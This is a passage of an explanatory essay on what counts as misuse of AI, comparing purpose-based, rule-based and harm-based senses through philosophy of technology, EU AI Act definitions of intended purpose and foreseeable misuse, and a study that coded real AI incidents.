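# What counts as misuse of AI: wrongful use, or use that evaluators disfavour

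## What is being asked when a use of AI is called misuse

Researchers, companies and governments use "misuse" as a standard category of AI risk. It covers harm that comes from a person putting an AI system to a bad use, rather than from the system breaking down. The usual examples are scam messages, malware and help with building weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, calls this category "malicious use" and lists it alongside malfunctions and "systemic risks", the effects of very wide adoption, such as job losses.

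Misuse is easy to identify when a tool has one job. If a hospital buys a program that reads chest X-rays and somebody uses it to sort job applicants, that is clearly misuse. Most of the current worry concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems or models that can do many different tasks and were not built for one application, such as chatbots, image generators and agents that operate a computer. The same ability often serves opposite ends, so a system that writes working software can also help to write malware. If such a system has no single proper use, it is not obvious what makes a particular use misuse. One answer is that a use counts as misuse only because whoever is judging dislikes it.

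### Who uses, and who judges

The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the EU AI Act's legal names for several of the parties. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's system under its own authority. The Act exempts personal, non-professional activity, so a clinic that runs a chatbot for its patients is a deployer, while a person at home asking the chatbot about a rash is a user.

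AI systems also affect people who never use them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) calls anyone affected by a system's use an "AI subject". Its examples include a group of independent Turkish media outlets that lost 60–80% of their search traffic after Google changed its algorithms.

Evaluators are the people who sort uses of AI into acceptable and unacceptable. Regulators and courts do it with the law. Providers do it with usage policies, binding lists of the uses they forbid or restrict, so a provider both sells the system and judges its customers. Researchers do it when they write tests. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a phone, has 1,381 short test items and ties every test case to laws and official sources. This leaves less to the researchers' own judgment, though they still had to choose which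 laws to use.

Four cases will recur:

- A fraudster has a chatbot write messages that appear to come from a bank, and sends them to several thousand people. Some of them reply with their passwords.
- A student has a chatbot generate an essay and hands it in under the student's own name. The teacher grades it alongside essays that classmates wrote themselves.
- A state agency runs a language model over data about citizens, looking for people who merit closer attention. The law of the country permits every step.
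- An election campaign uses a video generator to make its adverts. Some of the scenes in them never took place.

Some of these are contested uses, meaning that informed people of good faith disagree about whether to permit them.

### An older meaning of the word

"Misuse" was a technical term for a way of dealing with machines long before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley published a study of how people work with automation, such as aircraft landing systems, that distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* is when operators voluntarily switch the automation on or off. *Misuse* is when they rely on it too much, so that they stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is when they neglect it, commonly because of false alarms. If a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand and the alarm wrongly sounds on one in a hundred, crews hear about ten false alarms for every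 true one and stop listening. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without properly considering how the people still doing it will perform.

Readers of the AI risk literature will find this odd, because a misuser in the 1997 sense is typically a pilot or plant operator who trusts the machine too much and means no harm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, kept that meaning and treated misuse as inadvertent. One of their examples of misplaced reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours.

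Today this failing is usually called overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) equates it with the "misuse" of 1997 and describes it as typically unintentional. The paper gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases generated by a language model. Those lawyers misused the model in the 1997 sense, but most current lists of AI risks would not class their error as misuse. For example, the list that Allmendinger and colleagues apply, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, puts "Overreliance and unsafe use" in a different domain from "Malicious Actors & Misuse".

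So the word has already changed its meaning once, and what it implies about intent has nearly reversed. I don't think this history shows that "misuse" never had much content, as a sceptic might conclude, because the older sense was fairly definite. For example, there is an answer to whether the crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted their instruments more than they should have.

Misuse also differs from accidents and non-use. In an accident, the system fails without anyone using it for a harmful purpose. Allmendinger and colleagues' coding rules distinguish accidents from misuse by who drove the harm. Coders record false information if a chatbot invents a story about a politician and readers believe it, but misuse if a political group has the chatbot write the same story to spread it. Non-use, called "disuse" in 1997, does harm through lost benefits, as when the paper-mill operators Lee and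 See mention rejected automated controllers.

### Three senses of misuse

With those set aside, three senses remain in circulation:

- Misuse in the purpose sense is use that departs from what the maker intended the thing for.
- Misuse in the rule sense is use that breaks a rule in force, such as a law, a licence or a usage policy.
- Misuse in the harm sense is use by which someone means to cause harm, whatever the maker intended or the rules say.

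Each sense gives evaluators a standard (a purpose, a rule or an account of harm) for judging a use. People easily switch between senses. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, coders mark an incident as "misuse" when someone used a system against its provider's purpose. The same coders also choose a risk type from a list whose "misuse" domain requires deliberate harm. If an app's only function is to produce fake nude pictures of real people, a customer who makes one of a classmate is using it as its maker intended. That use is not misuse by the purpose standard, but it belongs under "Malicious Actors & Misuse" in the list of risks.

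### Describing a use and condemning it

Saying that the fraudster sent several thousand messages describes what happened, while saying that it was wrong evaluates it. Philosophers call words that seem to do both at once "thick", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "cruel", "selfish" and "rude" as examples. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that with such words the condemnation follows from the description. In her example, an act that causes offence by indicating lack of respect is rude, and calling it rude condemns it.

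The standard reply uses words that many people reject. Someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display, and even call it "lewd" in a neutral sense, without seeing anything bad in it. Similarly, a user can admit to breaking a provider's policy, accept that this is "misuse" in the sense of breaking a rule, and deny having done anything objectionable.

### Two kinds of "ought"

That separate question depends on a distinction between kinds of norm. Howard and Laskowski (2023) introduce it by comparing the reasons not to move a pawn three spaces with the reasons not to drive drunk. Chess has formal normativity, the "ought" that any rule system produces, whether or not anyone has reason to follow it. The case against drunk driving seems to have authoritative normativity, which gives people real reason to act, whatever the local rules are. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation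 of Authoritative Normativity*, describe this second kind as what would settle what people "really and truly" should do.

Etiquette shows why wrongful use is easy to confuse with use that evaluators disfavour. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette apply even to people who do not care about them. In her example, a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, and the member replies that he is resigning tomorrow and does not mind what the club thinks. The secretary need not withdraw the "should", because the club's rule is enough to support it. But the member may still have no reason to follow the rule.

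Formal standards still matter. Woods (2018) stresses in *The Authority of Formality* that people use them to assess one another and to license sanctions. For example, a provider can close a user's account for breaching a policy, even if the policy is foolish.

The authoritative kind is the more doubtful of the two. Foot herself concluded that moral judgments have no better claim to bind everyone than etiquette has. Other sceptics hold that every "ought" belongs to some standard, so there is a moral "ought" and a legal "ought" but no plain "ought" to rank them. Wodak (2018), in *Mere formalities*, replies with the case of a pimp who beat a woman with a pool cue. He knew it was immoral but did it because the pimps' code required it. If no standard ranks above another, he made no mistake in putting the code first. That implication is very hard to accept, but this doesn't prove that scepticism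 is false.

### The two views, and three meanings of "merely disfavoured"

The normative view is that calling a use misuse means claiming there is a real reason against it, and evaluators can be wrong about that. The disfavour view is that "misuse" only marks uses that some evaluator disapproves of. If every provider, court and test author came to approve of a use, it would stop being misuse on the disfavour view, but it might still be misuse on the normative view, because all of them might be mistaken. The normative view does not imply that current evaluators judge well. A person could even hold it and think that every claim of misuse is false, because no real reasons exist.

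"Merely disfavoured" is less exact than it sounds, and people who say it may have any of three claims in mind.

They may mean that the word expresses an attitude, much as booing does. A boo is neither true nor false, so on this reading an evaluator has nothing to get wrong. Philosophers call this position non-cognitivism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, many of its modern defenders try to show why people may still argue about moral judgments as if they were true or false. Such a defender would probably object to the "merely".

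They may instead mean that a use counts as misuse only relative to a standard. "That is misuse" would then be short for "that breaks this provider's policy" or "people like us disapprove of that". Reporting disapproval differs from expressing it, since a report can be false. On this view, an evaluator could go wrong by misreading the policy, but not by having the wrong policy. Evidence that judgments vary with background does not establish this view by itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools of censorship, grants that its writers' own background colours such assessments and still counts violations of human rights as misuse.

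Or they may mean that whoever controls the systems and writes the rules applies the word to other people's uses but not to their own. Evidence could settle that claim. In a related study, Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to such things as democratic processes and the information environment. However, those filings exist to inform investors, and the figures measure disclosure rather than use of the word "misuse".

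Even good evidence that people apply the label "misuse" selectively would not refute the normative view. If police stop only the drivers of cheap cars, they are acting unfairly, but every driver they stop may still have been speeding. The complaint that powerful users escape the label seems to depend on the normative view, since it assumes that some of their uses deserve the label.

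## Misuse as use against a designer's purpose

People commonly think that made things are *for* something. A drill is for making holes, and someone who uses one as a paperweight is using it for something else. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who counted a thing's end among its four causes. He used houses and statues to explain these causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. Philosophers now call a thing's purpose its proper function. Misuse in the purpose sense means using a thing against that function.

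An object's proper function has to come from the people who design and use it, because its physical makeup doesn't make any one of its capacities the proper one. An electric guitar, for example, can play licks and smash loudspeakers. De Ridder (2006) points out in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* that smashing a loudspeaker with a guitar is perfectly rational for someone who wants the loudspeaker smashed.

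### Use plans

The philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas begin with actions rather than objects. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) defines a use plan as a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects. To make coffee, for example, a person puts water in the pot, fills a filter with grounds and continues until the coffee is ready. The goal determines which steps matter and in what order. *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* (Houkes 2008) notes that a driver can fasten the seat belt and check the fuel in either order, but has to work the clutch before shifting gear. Using a thing means carrying out a use plan for it. This definition is very permissive, so baking an egg on a car's bonnet in Death Valley counts as using the car.

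On this analysis, designing means constructing a use plan and communicating it to other people. Designers need to describe a new object only if the plan calls for one that doesn't exist yet. Communication matters because a designer's intentions may be unclear or may change. Spencer Silver was looking for a strong glue and produced a very weak one, which another designer found ideal for removable sticky notes. If Silver's original intention determined what the glue was for, the glue on every sticky note would count as a failure. Houkes looks instead at the plan communicated to the people who use the notes. Designers often communicate a plan through a manual, though few people read them. They also use advertisements, demonstrations and the object's physical features, such as the weight that makes guests glad to hand back a hotel key.

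Houkes and Vermaas then assess a use in two separate ways. It is rational if the plan is an effective way to reach the user's goal, and proper if the plan has an established place in society, typically because recognised designers made it and passed it on. A use can be one without the other. Opening a paint tin with a screwdriver is rational because it works, but it is not proper because that is not what screwdrivers are for. Designers also make mistakes, so a customer who follows the instructions exactly can be using a product properly but not rationally, because the plan doesn't work.

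Houkes gives an example of misuse in the purpose sense by someone who means no harm. A driver trades in her old car for one that is identical except for its catalytic converter, and she keeps filling it with leaded petrol. The lead clogs the converter and the car runs badly. When she complains, the dealer can reply that she used the car incorrectly. But if she had no way of knowing about the change, she is not to blame. People can check the dealer's claim by finding out what the plan for using the car was and whether anybody told her.

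### Who answers for it when something goes wrong

Standing on chairs is common, but it is not what chairs are for. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, explains the difference by who can be blamed when something goes wrong. Somebody whose car won't start after normal use can blame the manufacturer or the mechanic, but somebody who stands on a swivel chair and falls off has nobody else to blame. Scheele defines an institution as a stable pattern of action that society enforces. Driving cars fits this definition, while standing on chairs is a stable pattern with no special enforcement.

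Scheele builds on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, an officer orders a soldier to appropriate a citizen's van. Unless some higher reason defeats it, the officer's authority rules out the usual objections to taking people's property, so the soldier is not supposed to weigh them against the order. Scheele thinks proper functions work in a similar but weaker way, supplying what he calls institutional reasons. These favour doing a job the standard way but don't rule out other ways, and people often admire a clever improvisation.

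A proper function determines who has which rights and duties. A person who uses a drill properly may expect it to work, and the maker may be liable if it fails. A person who uses it improperly takes on the risk. The user's duty is fairly thin, and resembles the terms of a warranty more than a prohibition. Scheele notes that philosophers normally read "proper" in an ethically neutral sense, so shooting people can be the proper function of a gun.

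### The force of "good" and "malfunctioning"

People also apply evaluative words to the artefacts themselves, though it is not obvious how norms could apply to a lump of metal. In *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), Franssen argues that such words are about users' reasons. Calling something a good drill means that its features give anyone who wants a hole drilled a reason to use it, while calling it a malfunctioning drill means that its features give people a reason *not* to drill with it. Franssen adds that the circumstances must be right and the user must have the necessary skills and know the use plan, so a good car gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive it to school.

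These reasons depend on what the user wants to do. A burnt-out iron is useless for ironing but makes an excellent paperweight, arguably a better one than a working iron, because nobody will need to iron with it. So even a malfunction is a reason against only one kind of use. Franssen also finds no general link between these reasons and moral ones, since the quality of a knife has no bearing on whether someone ought to kill a neighbour with it.

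When a manufacturer sells a thing for a purpose, its predictions about how the thing will behave amount to a promise to the buyer, so the manufacturer does have a moral obligation to base them on good grounds. Someone who sits on a cardboard box and falls through it has no such promise to appeal to, because the box wasn't sold as a seat.

Hans Radder argues in *Why Technologies Are Inherently Normative* (2009) that a technology has to keep working across different situations, and that it will do so only if the people around it behave suitably. Contact lenses need moisture and clean hands, and a nuclear reactor needs reliable operators and protection from saboteurs. Anyone who wants the technology must therefore accept the norm that people should behave in the ways it requires.

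Radder regards the first premise as at least as important as the second, and asks who that "somebody" is. He says he chooses to accept the discipline of wearing contact lenses but is forced to accept the burdens of nuclear energy. A person who doesn't want the result can agree about what achieving it would require and still see no reason to cooperate. So even if every technology brings norms with it, it doesn't follow that everyone has reason to obey them.

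### Harmless departures and harmful compliance

Misuse in the purpose sense is not always wrong. The paint tin is one example, and medicine offers a more serious one. Doctors prescribe a drug "off-label" when they use it for a condition, at a dose or in a group of patients that the regulator has not approved. This is often good medicine, because there can be good evidence for a use before it is added to the label.

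A departure from the designer's purpose can become an accepted use, as happened with aspirin. Its traditional use plan was an occasional high dose for pain. A later plan was a low daily dose to prevent blood clots, and Houkes and Vermaas describe the two as now existing side by side. By the purpose standard, a patient who took a daily aspirin for her heart before the newer plan was recognised was misusing it, but a patient who does the same today is not. This difference makes sense if "misuse" only means that society does not recognise the plan, but would be strange if it meant that there was something wrong with taking the tablet.

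A defender could reply that only *bad* departures from the designer's purpose count as misuse. That fits how people talk, but then something other than the departure has to make them bad.

The account also misses uses that are wrong even though they follow the design. In an essay for Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), Franssen discusses the machine in Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony", which cuts an account of a convict's misdeeds into his skin. It is quite a good instrument of torture, which is part of what makes it so terrible. An operator who follows the instructions is using it properly. The same is true of a customer of the app that makes fake nudes.

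Radder raises a related objection to an earlier version of the use-plan analysis. That version measures a plan's rationality by its usefulness to the user, so a plan for gas chambers would count as fully rational. He reports that Houkes and Vermaas acknowledge such problems and think they can solve them by adding to their basic assumptions. But any addition that condemned the gas chambers would have to judge the goal, and practical rationality in their sense concerns only the means.

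Franssen's own solution is to judge the act of designing instead of the use. He argues that an artefact is bad if there is a compelling reason not to bring it into existence. One can't tell this from the hardware alone, so one has to ask what the client wanted. A requirement that a knife cut easily through human skin sounds sinister, but the client may need a scalpel. Asking about the purpose can also uncover a harmful aim behind a requirement that sounds merely technical, such as that a landmine rise a metre before exploding.

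This is an improvement because it lets people condemn a purpose as well as departures from it, but they need a further standard to condemn the purpose by. It also fails to cover wrongful uses that hardly depart from what an artefact is for. Franssen, for example, sees no contradiction in holding that the Allies were not wrong to develop the atomic bomb, that the bomb was not a bad artefact in itself, and that dropping it on two cities in August 1945 was utterly wrong.

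### Why the first designer should have a say

This leaves open why a designer's plan should have any authority over later users, who make plans too. Gardeners, not brewers, discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables and told one another about it. The 9/11 attackers used airliners as flying bombs, which probably no manufacturer had imagined. Houkes accepts that such people count as designers, because designing is a role that anyone can play. Professional designers differ in that society and the law privilege their plans over other people's, though he adds that this does not make their plans more rational.

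Some of this privilege is justified because professionals usually know more. Buyers of a new car believe that it will get them to work because engineers designed it to. But Houkes points out that this reliance fades. The owner of a five-year-old car will cite her own experience instead. The designer's judgment therefore matters most when a product is new or hard to understand. It carries weight on what works and what is dangerous, but no special weight on which goals are worth pursuing. For example, an aircraft maker knows how much load the wings can bear, but nobody needs its opinion to know that flying an airliner into a building is wrong.

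The rest of the designer's privilege is a convention that users can change. Scheele argues that if everyone used an artefact differently from how its designer intended, its proper function would soon change, because society gave the designer the authority to set that function. Identical objects can have different proper functions in different communities.

Radder thinks that the use-plan analysis favours the engineers' point of view, and a case he takes from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich illustrates the problem. French designers made a solar lighting kit for several African countries and tried to make it foolproof. They fixed the length of the wires and chose nonstandard plugs so that users could not interfere with it. But users needed to interfere with the kit when parts broke, and the design prevented them from replacing those parts and local electricians from repairing it.

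### A product for almost any task

It is hard to say what the designer's plan for a language model is. Houkes and Vermaas noticed this difficulty with mobile phones, which have so many functions that they figure in "many determinate use plans, or none clearly". The difficulty is much greater when a provider sells a model for writing, coding, translation and conversation. The model might have no purpose at all, a very wide one, or a different one for each deployer.

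Suppose the model has no use plan. The provider tells customers to type a request and read the reply, but leaves the goal to them. A use plan gets its structure from a goal, so these steps hardly amount to a plan. Nobody could then misuse the model in the sense of using it against its designer's purpose, not even a fraudster who has it write messages from a fake bank.

Suppose instead that the purpose is very wide, such as producing whatever text the user asks for. The fraudster is then using the model properly. The provider will want to narrow the purpose to something like "any lawful task that harms nobody", and many usage policies read like statements of such a purpose. Under this narrower purpose the fraudster is misusing the model, but only because of the added restrictions, which come from the law and from a view about harm.

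But providers also train general-purpose models to refuse some requests, and users can learn something about the intended use from a refusal, much as guests can from the heavy hotel key. So a general-purpose model may well have a communicated plan with fairly definite limits. This doesn't settle whether the provider has put those limits in the right place.

Letting each deployer set the purpose gives the clearest answers. Houkes and Vermaas give the example of the Rhine, which is properly an industrial coolant in some places, where people may not swim or fish in it, and properly swimming water in others. Similarly, a clinic's chatbot may be for answering patients' questions about their treatment, even though another company sells the same underlying model as a writing assistant. A patient who gets the clinic's chatbot to write a job application departs from its purpose but does little or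 no harm. Product safety law also relies on a maker's stated purpose, which is easier to state for a clinic's chatbot than for the underlying model.

But deployers can have bad purposes. The state agency that searches its citizens' data has set the purpose itself, and its staff follow it exactly, so the purpose standard would not count the search as misuse even if it is wrong. The same is true of a criminal gang that builds a scam-writing tool on somebody else's model. Letting the provider's purpose override the gang's would bring back the question of why the first designer should have authority. It would also give the wrong result if the provider had the bad purpose.

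Providers sell chatbots for tasks like writing essays, so the student who had one write an essay has not obviously misused the chatbot. But the student has used the assignment against its purpose, because the school set it to find out what each student could do.

### The kind of "ought" this sense delivers

Claims about misuse in the purpose sense can be true or false. The dealer was right that leaded petrol was not part of the plan for the new car, and he would have been right even if nobody had disapproved of using it. So this sense of "misuse" does not just express an evaluator's dislike. But the claim is true because of a social arrangement about whose plan counts, so the "ought" involved has formal normativity, like that of chess or etiquette.

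There are often real reasons to follow a designer's purpose. A driver who wants her catalytic converter to last has a reason to buy unleaded petrol, and a drug company that warns against exceeding a dose usually knows something that the patient doesn't. In cases like these, a departure from the purpose is evidence that there may be a reason against the use. The strength of that evidence depends on what the designer knew and whether it still applies. The evidence is weak when the user understands the risks as well as the designer does, as when someone opens a paint tin with a screwdriver, knowing that the worst likely outcome is a bent screwdriver.

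## Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in product safety law

A maker's legal duties depend on what its product is for, so regulators need a way to establish that. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use "intended by the provider", including where and under what conditions people are to use it. Regulators can establish this purpose from what the provider has said in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but that could come about because people behave in predictable ways, or because the system interacts with another one, which may itself be an AI system.

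This is misuse in the purpose sense. The provider's documents have the same role as the communicated use plan in Houkes and Vermaas's account. Other definitions in Article 3 also depend on intended purpose. A system's "performance", for example, is its ability to achieve that purpose, so a tool for screening X-rays doesn't perform badly just because it can't translate French.

The idea of foreseeable misuse is older than AI law. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, treats it as use that the supplier does not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a child may well stand on an open oven door, so the maker should build an oven that won't tip over. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, has almost the same definition as the AI Act. The main difference, in the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman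 reproduces, is that it lacks the AI Act's closing words about other AI systems. According to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, the EU's general product safety rules cover products that consumers are likely to use, even if the maker did not intend them for consumers.

### What the definition is for

Product safety law requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a child climbing on an oven door, as well as intended use. Under the EU's AI Act, this matters most for "high-risk" systems, which pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their providers must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

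Article 3(13) does not mention harm, malice or fault. Suppose a company sells a program for finding fractures in adults' X-rays, and a doctor uses it on a fourteen-year-old's X-ray because no specialist is available. The definition counts this as misuse, and the company should probably have foreseen it, but the doctor may have made the best choice available. A patient who has a clinic's chatbot write a job application is also misusing it, and so is a fraudster who has it write messages from a fake bank. The definition covers all three because it is about what the provider should prepare for. It also covers misuse without a human misuser, as when one company's AI agent sends medical questions to another company's shopping assistant.

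Lawmakers have to add a rule if they want to condemn a user. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. Even without that purpose, a provider breaks it if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards that take foreseeable misuse into account.

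A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only by using a system *for the purpose of* generating the material. A furniture company that makes its catalogue with a poorly safeguarded image generator doesn't break the ban, even if the generator's provider has broken the law. Nor does a deployer that generates the material by accident. Foreseeable misuse therefore helps determine what the provider has to do, but not whether the deployer is liable.

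The ban also covers apps whose only function is to make fake nudes, although customers use them exactly as their makers intended. The regulation's preamble justifies the ban by the harm, describing such material as sexual violence and abuse. Lawmakers could not have reached that judgment from the apps' intended purpose.

### Systems without a particular purpose

This scheme works best when a provider can state a system's purpose in a sentence. That is difficult for general-purpose AI systems, which Article 3 describes partly by their capability "to serve a variety of purposes". Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules developed for systems with one task often fit general-purpose systems badly. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and screening tenants all support decisions about people, so they raise similar worries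 about fairness and transparency. A general-purpose model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with programming, so it also raises worries about unsuitable material for children, leaks of clients' confidential information and insecure code.

Wang and colleagues argue that because these uses "lack a shared purpose", a rule for the whole model has to leave out the details that make each use risky. Regulators must then rely on technical properties such as the model's size, which are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating particular uses and their effects instead.

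Their argument is about regulation in general, but it also reveals a problem with foreseeable misuse. A provider that presents a chatbot as good for anything leaves almost no misuse to foresee, while one that excludes a long list of uses turns many common requests into misuse, most of it easy to foresee. For example, people will predictably ask a chatbot about their symptoms if it gives fluent answers, even if its terms of service prohibit this.

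Performance is also harder to measure for a general-purpose model. If a system predicts loan defaults, evaluators can test it on past loans whose outcomes they know. A general-purpose model has no such obvious target, so they test broad capabilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues say these capabilities are often only weakly connected to how well the model does real tasks.

### Whether a provider can choose its duties by drafting

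A provider writes the documents that establish a system's intended purpose, and that purpose largely determines whether the system is high-risk. If a provider's usage policy bars customers from using its chatbot for recruitment, recruitment is outside the intended purpose, and the provider can argue that the chatbot isn't a high-risk system. If that argument succeeds, the provider avoids the high-risk requirements, including the duty to assess foreseeable misuse. An employer who turns the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants may take on those requirements instead, because Article 25 can make a third party responsible as a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

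The European Commission addressed this problem in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable also has high-risk purposes, unless the provider consistently limits its application or excludes those uses. This holds especially when the uses are feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Article 3(12) does not name usage policies, but the draft lists them with terms of service and contracts among the documents that show a system's purpose.

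The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for providers who want to rebut it. Many such providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) tells providers that broad disclaimers won't work, and advises drafting promotional materials, contracts and instructions carefully.

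That advice suggests that the wording of a provider's documents still matters a great deal. A provider can't sell a chatbot to recruiters and disclaim recruitment in the small print. But a provider who clearly excludes recruitment in every document and doesn't promote it can apparently still keep it out of the intended purpose. The draft makes it harder to shift duties, because the provider has to give up advertising the use.

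The draft also stretches the word "intended". Perhaps nobody at a company thought about using its chatbot to rank job applicants, but if the company markets the chatbot for every kind of office work, ranking applicants becomes one of its intended purposes. Regulators would attribute a purpose to the provider based on how it presents the product. This is sensible if the aim is to stop providers from avoiding their duties, but it makes intended purpose depend less on what anyone had in mind.

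According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, and there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The European Union's July amendments left the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse unchanged. But some of them increase what a provider can achieve by drafting, and others reduce it. Under the amended Article 25, a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one can normally demand technical documentation and other help from the original provider. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified in writing that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

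A usage restriction alone is not enough to comply with the ban on intimate images. The regulation's preamble lists usage restrictions as one possible safeguard, along with others such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider of an image generator therefore has to consider what people can get the system to do, including through foreseeable attempts to get round its safeguards.

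### Whose intention counts

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's purpose depends on the provider's intention, not that of the deployer, user or regulator. The July amendments use the same approach for safety components, whose purpose, according to the preamble, "is determined by the provider".

It can be hard to tell who a system's provider is under the AI Act. Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. If one company trains a language model and a second company uses it to build a clinic's chatbot, which it sells under its own name, the second company is the chatbot's provider, so its purpose is the intended one. A state agency that commissions a system for searching its citizens' data and runs it under its own name is also a provider, so the Act takes the agency's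 own purpose as the intended one.

While the employer is only a deployer, ranking applicants with a chatbot is misuse if the provider has effectively excluded that use. If the employer changes the chatbot's purpose and so becomes its provider, the same ranking becomes the intended use. The employer then takes on more duties, which may protect the applicants. But the ranking could be just as fair or unfair as before, so whether it counts as misuse doesn't depend on whether it wrongs the applicants.

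The provider's intent can also be unclear, since a company's lawyers may exclude a use that its sales staff promote. Under the draft guidelines, regulators can handle such conflicts by looking at the provider's overall presentation.

### Coding real incidents by purpose

Having people sort real cases can show whether they can apply these definitions without judging harm. Allmendinger and colleagues included such a task in their study of what companies tell investors about AI risks. They combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 AI incidents and compared these with 18,229 filings to the US securities regulator. Their main results concern the 1,901 incidents that involved a company with an annual filing in force before the incident and another periodic filing after it.

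Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, did the main coding, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently recoded samples. The researchers compared Opus's coding with a human coder's on 100 incidents and resolved disagreements by hand. The models had to support each label with an exact quotation from the records.

The codebook refers to Article 3(12) and 3(13) for misuse. A coder first states in one clause what the provider presents the system as being for, then compares this with the use that led to the harm. The use is "within purpose" if the system was doing what it is evidently for, even if the harm came from an error, bias or bad design. It is "misuse" if somebody used the system in a way that doesn't fit that purpose, and the coder records whether the person was a deployer, a user or a third party such as a fraudster. "Unclear" is only for cases where the records don't show how anyone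 used the system. Coders don't decide whether a misuse was foreseeable, because the codebook treats that as a legal question.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not report what share of incidents the coders marked as misuse, or how often coders agreed on that label. They do report 88% agreement between two models, but that figure is for how well companies' filings described the harms in a sample of incidents. The only information they give about who misused the systems is that in most fraud incidents it was a user or a third party, such as someone running deepfake scam adverts on Facebook.

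Other figures are easy to mistake for the missing one, but they measure what people meant to do, which may or may not match what the provider intended. The risk category "Malicious Actors & Misuse", which requires deliberate harm, contains 43% of the 9,001 incidents and 8% of the 1,901. MIT's *Incident overview* reports that about half of recorded incidents were intentional.

The codebook usefully warns coders not to copy the "purpose" fields in the incident databases, because in cases of misuse these often record the misuser's aim. In MIT's overview, for instance, the most common primary purpose is "Deepfake Video Generation". That plausibly describes what a fraudster was doing with a video generator, but its provider may well have sold it for making adverts.

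So the study shows that researchers can write rules for this sense of misuse that mostly avoid judging harm, though it is still unknown whether coders can follow them consistently. The rules don't exclude harm completely, since they count cases where a system "worked as designed but was turned to harm" as misuse. Coders probably rely heavily on that phrase when the system is general-purpose. A chatbot that writes a convincing fake message from a bank is doing what it is evidently for, writing text. If no provider's document excludes fraud, a coder who calls this misuse is probably relying on the harm to the recipients.

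This is hard to check because every incident in the databases involves harm, so the coders never had to classify a harmless departure, such as the patient's job application. Allmendinger and colleagues have released their labels and codebook, so other researchers could count the misuse labels and measure agreement. They could also give coders pairs of cases with the same provider documents and the same request, where only one use harms anybody. If coders called only the harmful one misuse, they would be judging harm rather than purpose.

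## Misuse as the deliberate use of AI to do harm

Most definitions of misuse in AI safety require that somebody meant to cause harm, and do not refer to the designer's purpose. They cover the fraudster and also the customer of the fake-nude app, whose use is not misuse under the purpose standard. The published definitions differ on who can be a misuser, what that person has to intend and who decides what counts as harm.

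### The definitions and their parts

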